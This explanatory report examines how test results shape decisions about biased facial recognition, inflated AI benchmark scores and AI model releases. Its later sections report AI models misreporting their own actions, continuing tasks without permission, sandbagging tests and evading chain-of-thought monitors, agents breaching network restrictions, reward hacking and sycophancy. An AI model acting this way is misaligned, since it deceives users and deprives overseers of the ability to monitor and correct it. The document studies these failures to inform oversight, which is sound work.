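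Amsterdam had made it easier to stop Smart Check by setting it up as a pilot of fixed length. According to the register, the city would decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents. The journalists report that the pilot failed on effectiveness as well as fairness, so the city gave up little by stopping. The decision would have been harder if Smart Check had been unfair but very good at catching fraud.

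### British police and the match threshold

British police had a face-search system that was useful to them but biased. They can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a security camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They make over 300,000 such searches a year.

The software scores each custody photograph for how similar it is to the suspect's face and shows the officer those that score above a threshold. The threshold police set affects how often the software is wrong and how unequal its mistakes are. As an invented example, suppose police run 1,000 searches for white suspects and 1,000 for Black suspects, and half of the 2,000 suspects are in the database.

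| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for white suspects that suggest an innocent person | 20 | 2 |
| Searches for Black suspects that suggest an innocent person | 80 | 3 |
| Suspects correctly found | 990 | 800 |

The higher threshold almost removes the inequality and prevents 95 wrong suggestions, but police also lose 190 correct ones. Officers with unsolved crimes will notice the missing leads, while the people whom the software no longer wrongly suggests will never know that the change helped them.

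The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a public measurement institute, tested the facial recognition software that police used for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. When the suspect was in the database, the software found the right person more than 99% of the time at the setting police used, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. But the NPL found that it misidentified women and Black and Asian people significantly more often than white men. DESIblitz reports that police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024.

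In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, Wilding and Boffey report that police forces complained that a more accurate version of the technology produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the one they knew was biased. They relied on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. Liberty (2025), a civil rights group, says the documents show that police knew about the bias for over a year. The Home Office says it acted on the National Physical Laboratory's findings.

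The NPL's report on the test came out through official channels on 5 December 2025, alongside a government consultation, as the association of police and crime commissioners noted that day (APCC, 2025). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had heard about the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

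That statement confirms the bias and the silence but not the lobbying, for which the council's documents are still the main evidence. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the police inspectorate's 2026 report does discuss the changes to the threshold after the NPL's test.

Police can defend the lower threshold on the grounds that a match is only a lead, and an investigator is supposed to find other evidence before arresting anybody. If that always happened, a wrong suggestion would waste some police time and perhaps lead to an awkward visit. But the inspectors found that investigators didn't always look for it. A match is not legal evidence of identity, yet about a third of the database users who answered a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this. Only 13% of eligible users responded, and those who didn't may well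 know less.

The checks on individual searches were weak too. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their records, but only two had audited the correct number, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Ten had audited more, seven hadn't appointed an auditor, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none. The inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action, but the records are too poor to show the total.

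Police were still using the biased algorithm when the inspectors reported, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch points out. The Home Office and the police chiefs told the ICO they were responding with more training, oversight reports and equality assessments, and planned to replace the algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The government says a newer algorithm was highly accurate and free of bias in independent tests, and plans to offer it to forces in 2027. On that schedule, the replacement would arrive more than two years after police leaders learned about the problem.

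### Why the results had different effects

Publication seems to have helped with Gender Shades, and secrecy probably helped the British police keep their setting. An insider could have told the ICO about the bias for more than a year, but evidently nobody did. However, Amsterdam stopped using its system without public pressure, and employers in New York can publish a bad ratio without changing anything.

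Who controlled the decision also mattered. Amsterdam ran the pilot, would have used the system and had said when it would decide. Microsoft and IBM could fix their own products without anyone's permission. Responsibility was divided in Britain, where the Home Office commissioned the test, the police chiefs' council represented the forces, and the forces ran the searches. Those who wanted more leads could lobby without opposition from the people more likely to face a false match, who didn't know about the issue.

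This comparison can't show whether the responses differed because of ownership or because of how much would be lost by giving up each system. Smart Check was a small pilot that didn't work well, whereas police had used face searches since 2013 and valued them. Amsterdam's officials might have lobbied too if they had stood to lose thousands of leads.

No law in these cases clearly required anyone to fix a system because its results were unequal. Local Law 144 requires a published audit. British public bodies have a general duty to consider equality, but they can meet it without changing the software. The inspectors found no comprehensive law on police face recognition.

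The British government proposes to let a regulator outside the police act on a failed bias test. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, police would have to show independent evidence that their software doesn't discriminate by age, sex or race, and the new regulator could pause its use. But the same software can pass at one threshold and fail at another. When the NPL tested one police system in 2023, it found no significant difference between groups provided that police set the threshold at 0.6, Computer Weekly reported. A force that passed at that setting and then lowered it to get more leads would need a new test.

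## Benchmark scores: how selection and reporting change what they show

AI developers can influence their benchmark scores, just as British police could affect the result of a bias test by choosing the threshold. Developers can test many versions of a model and report only the best score, report scores for a version they never release, choose a favourable set-up, or leave out benchmarks where the model did badly. The published scores can all be accurate and still support a misleading claim.

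### The best of 27 scores

LMArena, a website also called Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. A model that scores 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time.

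Every score depends partly on luck because the number of votes is limited. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,400 and a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 10 points. The best of the 27 will score about 1,420 on average. A single variant has only about a 2% chance of scoring that high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 will is 46%. If the company publishes only the best score, it is reporting a real result, but one that overstates the model's true score by about 20 points on average.

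In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private model variants from Meta on LMArena in March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March and tracked which unnamed models belonged to which company. LMArena published results only for publicly available models, so nobody outside saw how the discarded variants had scored.

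Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this was ordinary statistical noise. It was right, because the margins of error imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, which would make two identical copies differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company benefits from that noise if it can submit two copies and keep the better score.

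The two sides disagree more about how much a company can gain. Singh and colleagues give two estimates that are hard to reconcile: about 100 points from 10 variants in one summary of their simulation, and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena says the result depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own simulation, using real votes, found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points.

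| Identical variants tested | Expected luck in the best score, in standard errors | If the standard error is 11 points | If the standard error is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 11 points |

More votes help a lot, since four times as many votes halve the standard error. Going from 27 variants to 50 makes little difference.

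Real variants differ in quality, however. LMArena argues in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation confused luck with real differences in quality, and that a benchmark is meant to find the best model. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants and the random error in measuring them each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-scoring variant will then score about 28 points above the average variant. Half of that lead reflects real quality, which helps the company choose which variant to release. The rest is luck and will fade as new votes come in.

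LMArena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to keep that label until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. This is sensible for the leaderboard, but it doesn't correct press releases that already quote the first score.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena also disagree about who could test models privately. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew private testing was allowed. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena replied that any developer could test privately under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. Even if LMArena is right, the policy most helps companies with dozens of variants to submit.

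The same selection could get an unsafe model through a safety test. In an invented example, a company allows at most 5% harmful answers on a test of 1,000 prompts, and every version of its model has a true rate of 6%. Each version has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 27 versions, the chance that at least one passes is over 90%. Retesting the winner on 1,000 new prompts would probably expose the problem, because that version would again have only about a 10% chance of passing.

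### Llama 4 and the version nobody could use

The LMArena score of 1,417 that appeared to put Llama 4 Maverick in second place came from a different version of the model than the one Meta released in April 2025. Meta's launch announcement, reproduced in Simon Willison's *Llama 4*, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". In small print, Meta said it had optimised this version for conversation, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

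LMArena said Meta should have been clearer, and it published more than 2,000 of the contests for the public to examine. The experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, 30 places below the experimental version, and luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

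The experimental version may not have been the better model. Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, thought that its juvenile manner was hurting the launch, but that the released model was "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone, according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*.

A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also did well on LMArena. Meta said this before Singh and colleagues published their count, so it isn't a reply to them. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that LMArena confirmed helping Meta with testing before the release, as it had helped many other developers. LMArena's (2025) policy still limits the leaderboard to generally available models.

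### What insiders said about Llama 4

Soon after the launch, an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum made the more serious allegation that Meta's leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the training data. The writer claimed to work on AI at Meta. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed the model's uneven quality on services that were still setting it up. VentureBeat describes the post as unverified, and many readers doubted it was authentic.

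Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a different account to the Financial Times in early 2026. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

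This goes further than Meta's small print, which mentioned one special version on one leaderboard, but it doesn't support the claim that Meta trained on the test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* points out that LeCun had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach, and he criticised Meta's AI strategy in the same interview.

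He may well be right. Senior scientists hear about work they didn't do themselves, and Welch found that companies confirmed secondhand reports more often than firsthand ones. But he gave the newspaper a comment as an outgoing executive, about nine months after the release. A documented disclosure would have listed which version was used for each benchmark and included the scores Meta left out, along with messages showing who made the choice. Meta could then have disputed particular facts, and outsiders could have checked them.

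AIWI's 16 anonymous cases include an allegation about the specially optimised version of Llama 4. AIWI acknowledges that it didn't ask the companies to corroborate the allegations. This one adds little to what was already known, because Meta had disclosed that version itself.

### One model, two harnesses

A developer can also raise a score without changing the model, by changing the harness, the software that gives the model each task, passes on its answers and controls what it can remember. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The foundation published results from two harnesses on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

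| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. At high effort, these additions raised the score by 45 points. The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best score from six effort settings. Picking the best matters much less with the Provider Adapter, where all six scores are within about three points of each other.

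OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness was unfair to its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, so its figure is probably closer to what a customer would experience. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same simple interface.

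Either harness is reasonable to use, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other isn't. The comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this comparison without a warning. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score, so the progress was real but smaller than the headline suggested.

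Even careful testers can leave out the conditions under which they got a result. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In the quotation, he doesn't mention that this figure came from the Provider Adapter, though readers can work this out from ARC Prize's full results.

The incentive reverses when the test measures a dangerous skill, such as hacking. A developer that wants to release the model may then prefer the weaker harness, because a low score makes the model look safer. If customers or criminals can use a better harness, the low score is weak evidence of what they could do with the model.

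### Faults in the test itself

An honestly reported score can also mislead if the benchmark's questions are flawed. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to improve an older coding benchmark. The model gets a description of a real software bug and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the older benchmark and kept 500.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, out of the 500 in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark (OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026)). One problem required fixes to use a particular function name that the description didn't mention. A model that failed all the faulty problems and solved everything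 else would score 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI had chosen those 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so the audit was more likely to find tests that reject correct fixes than tests that accept bad ones. The audit also found signs that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought were almost impossible, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions.

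OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would have scored only about 70%, so at least a third of the broken tasks must have counted as solved. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

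OpenAI deserves credit for publishing faults in two benchmarks it had promoted. It also stood to gain, since tests that reject correct fixes make its models look worse. The faults matter for safety because OpenAI uses capability tests when it decides whether and how to release a model. It acknowledges that flawed tests can misrepresent the case that a model is safe.

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse* presents an outsider's audit of the whole set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The outsider reported this to the maintainers but got no reply.

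### What outsiders can detect

Anyone with access to a released model can repeat a published test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 on that benchmark. Repeating a test can reveal that a company scored a different version of the model, as happened with Maverick, or that the result depends on the harness, but it can't show that the questions were good. It can also be expensive. Each of ARC Prize's Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

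Outsiders can check a benchmark's questions if they are public, but public questions are more likely to end up in training data. Keeping them private reduces that risk, but readers then have to trust whoever wrote them. Outsiders can sometimes tell that a model was trained on the answers, as OpenAI did with its competitors' models, but they would need internal messages or training data records to tell whether anyone included the answers on purpose.

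Omitted results are even harder to check. A reader may notice that a company has stopped reporting a benchmark. OpenAI explained why it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, but a company could drop a benchmark because of a bad score and give no explanation. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants only because the contests took place on a public website. When a company runs a benchmark on its own computers, outsiders can't see how many versions it tried.

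Publishing the number of attempts would help readers even without the scores. If they knew that a company had picked the best of 27 similar variants, they could allow for luck having raised its score by up to about two standard errors. Singh and colleagues also want LMArena to publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Without such rules, an employee would need the list of test runs, with the version, date and score of each, to show that a company had hidden its weak results.

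## Release decisions at AI companies: failed tests overruled and failed tests heeded

Executives who decide on a release can see the poor test results their company leaves out of its announcements. In several well-documented cases, they knew about a warning before the launch and had to choose whether to act on it.

### Google's Bard

Google asked employees to try its chatbot Bard shortly before opening it to the public in March 2023. One called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third thought its scuba diving advice could kill people. This comes from Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers.

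In February 2023, a Google employee posted an internal message calling the company's chatbot, Bard, "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong. In March, members of the team that checked products against Google's AI principles submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. Their boss, Jen Gennai, reportedly overruled them. Google then released Bard as an "experiment".

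Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added more risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. If so, those leaders received the warning and launched anyway. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some of its staff thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

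In the shipping model, a warning that 7,000 people have seen is very likely to get out, so *q* is high. But employees said Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of anything labelled an experiment. If the leaders were right, the label made *F*, the company's loss from exposure, small enough to ignore. Bloomberg published its account in April, about a month after the launch. Ethics staff told its reporters that speaking up had become futile.

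Google had also considered lowering its standards before any test took place. It scored products for readiness in several categories, and in December 2022, after the success of ChatGPT, Gennai told her team that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety would still need a score of 100%, but for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, 80% or 85% might be enough instead of 99%. Lowering the pass mark has the same effect as overruling a failed test, but leaves no failed test for anyone to report.

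### One week to test GPT-4o

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. That left the safety team one week to test for catastrophic risks, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party. Three people familiar with the matter said some of the team felt pressured to rush.

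This was a rushed test rather than a failed one. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post identified no danger that a longer test would have caught.

A representative of the testing team said he had told OpenAI's leaders in April that time was short, and that they had agreed on a fallback. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a good idea, because a company with a tested substitute loses much less by acting on a failed test. But a substitute doesn't help testers find faults faster. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders, also had limited time to look at the results.

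Anonymous sources who feared retaliation made the story public. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The testing team's representative thought a week of testing had been enough, but said OpenAI had decided not to do it that way again, and the company promised more time in future.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days after the launch and complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products".

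### An update that felt slightly off

OpenAI had a clearer warning in April 2025, before it updated GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Before the launch, automated tests found no serious problem, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for it.

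The company had to decide whether to hold back an update because of a few testers' impressions, even though its measurements were favourable. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the testers.

The user trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, then used the same kind of rating to help evaluate it. A model that has learned to please people will probably get more thumbs up whether or not it has become more helpful. The expert testers were among the few people who could notice the difference between a more pleasing model and a more helpful one.

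The decision is easier to defend without hindsight. "Slightly off" could describe a dangerous model or one with a minor quirk of style, and a company that blocked an update whenever somebody felt uneasy would release very few. Software updates are also fairly easy to reverse, which limits the harm from a mistake. But according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from the same week, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a bad update could affect many of them even if it was reversed within days.

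Anyone who used the model could see the fault, so no whistleblower was needed this time. Users complained that the model had become too eager to please, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The company then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgment and other measurements looked good. Before that, it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress.

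### GPT-6 Astra and the model's written reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after tests showed that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models like these write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Staff and automated monitors check it for signs that a model plans to deceive someone or break a rule.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

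OpenAI's leaders understood the importance of the monitoring they were losing. In 2025, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues had co-written a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

OpenAI itself published the bad result on the day of the release, along with its reasons for going ahead. The evasion had mostly occurred in tests that told the model to evade. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, and found it better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI also added monitoring to every outside use in which the model operates tools.

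In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a reassuring figure that is hard to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80% of the cases, giving 80 flags. Astra would get 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitors were just as good, or if it misbehaved 100 times and they caught only 40% of the cases. If the flags depended on reading the chain of thought, a fall in flags could mean better behaviour, worse monitoring or some of each. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but those tests are also less trustworthy when a model can do badly on a test undetected. OpenAI acknowledged that it needs ways to check a model's alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought.

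Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs the same parts of a model repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI’s Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several outside experts were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

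A stated minimum result would make later release decisions easier to judge. OpenAI's safety overview compares Astra's monitorability with Sol's but gives no minimum that Astra had to reach. Readers can see that the result got worse, but they can't tell whether the model failed.

### Two releases that tests reportedly stopped

Later that September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Rai reports that in some tests the model had given inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

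The model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. This may be part of the same tendency, since a model that pushes through obstacles will probably finish more tasks and also overstep its limits more often. A test that counted only finished tasks would have favoured the launch, just as the user ratings had favoured the sycophantic update, but this time OpenAI acted on the unfavourable results.

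The decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to let deceptive behaviour block a launch, but other pressures could also explain it. The company was under scrutiny after its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, and it had just paused some training after another agent got past its network restrictions.

Cancelling this release was also probably a smaller loss for OpenAI than cancelling GPT-6 Astra would have been. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, much as they could have kept using the earlier version of GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI plans to find out what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model, so a later version of GPT-6 may still include the work.

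The public learned of the decision from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the paper on the record that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal didn't identify the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor, according to The Free Press Journal, so outsiders can't check how far it fell short.

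Meta's account is harder to verify. The company says it halted the release of its chatbot product because of poor red-team results, which later emerged in New Mexico's lawsuit.

In March 2026, the jury in New Mexico found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its social media platforms. The jurors found thousands of violations, with a total penalty of $375 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* (2026). The verdict was about the platforms and doesn't contradict what Meta says about its chatbot. But because the jury found that Meta had concealed safety information, a dated record of the decision to cancel the product would be more convincing than the company's word.

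If Meta's account is accurate, its internal testers did what a red team should do, and nobody outside the company would have heard about it without the lawsuit.

### OpenAI's rules for dangerous models

OpenAI and Anthropic have written policies that tie certain test results to release decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve AI. For each, it defines a "High" level, at which a model would make existing dangers significantly worse, and a "Critical" level, at which a model could create a new kind of danger.

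OpenAI staff first run automated tests with warning scores they set in advance. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical level and can ask for a closer investigation. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

Staff then write a second report on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the remaining risk is low enough and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The leaders can reject the recommendation, but a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

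These rules apply to few of the failures described above. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bad scuba advice falls far short of that, and so does flattery, unless it seriously harms a very large number of people. OpenAI issued this version of the framework ten days before it finished rolling out the sycophantic update. In the same revision, it stopped tracking persuasion because it thought the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm.

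The rules did apply to GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also had to show that the safeguards would work even if the model could undermine them, for example by evading monitors. If this requirement was still in force in September 2026, OpenAI was in effect claiming, by releasing Astra, that its other protections made up for the weaker monitoring.

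The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this and judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Safety experts disagreed about the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing an updated framework when no law required it.

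### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. One executive told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that the overall risk could rise if a careful company stops while others continue, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

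Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. Such a model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first situation is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, and it can't yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and the delay then lasts until Anthropic's own protections are at least as good as theirs. Otherwise, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but it doesn't promise to.

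| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with criticism from other staff |
| Who makes the decision | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board does | One of its committees oversees the decisions | Receives the decision, and must approve the risk report in some cases |
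| How competitors matter | OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones | They determine whether Anthropic promises to delay |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must both approve a risk report when a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that even then, Anthropic could publish a report that calls the industry's overall risk unacceptably high and still proceed.

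The strength of the argument about competitors depends on the type of danger. Suppose a competitor's model, already on sale, creates a 4% chance of a disaster, and a second company's model would create the same chance by itself. If the danger comes from criminals who would use whichever model they could get, the second release may add almost nothing. But if each model might cause a disaster through its own unpredictable faults, the combined chance is about 7.8%. So a company that finds signs of deception or sabotage in its own model can't excuse them by pointing out that criminals could use another model.

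Critics also worry that the new policy leaves Anthropic to judge its own arguments. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models. He still preferred that it drop its commitments openly rather than break them quietly, and thought changing the policy just before a release would have been much worse.

Anthropic could always rewrite even a firm pledge. The board must now approve any changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes a list of them. This doesn't prevent Anthropic from waiving a pledge, but employees and outsiders can at least see when it has.

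Anthropic also promises to share each complete risk report with at least 200 employees. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of exposing a badly ignored danger, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87%. Until July 2026, the company had promised to share the complete reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive for such a large group.

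### Staff who doubt the next models can be released

In November 2026, Axios published Mills's account of employees' worries about models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released. Her sources said the most advanced models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. One cause was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. More capable models are better at finding ways to earn the reward without doing what the developer wanted, including by getting around safety limits.

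Both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models to the public and use them only internally. Some sources also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Mills describes warnings about future decisions. The companies had not released these models, partly because they had struggled to make them safe enough. In that sense, Mills's account is evidence that failed tests were delaying releases. Anthropic's spokesperson also said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI's said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

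But a model can do harm before its release, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged. Cancelling a launch solves only part of the problem if the company still uses the model to help develop its successor.

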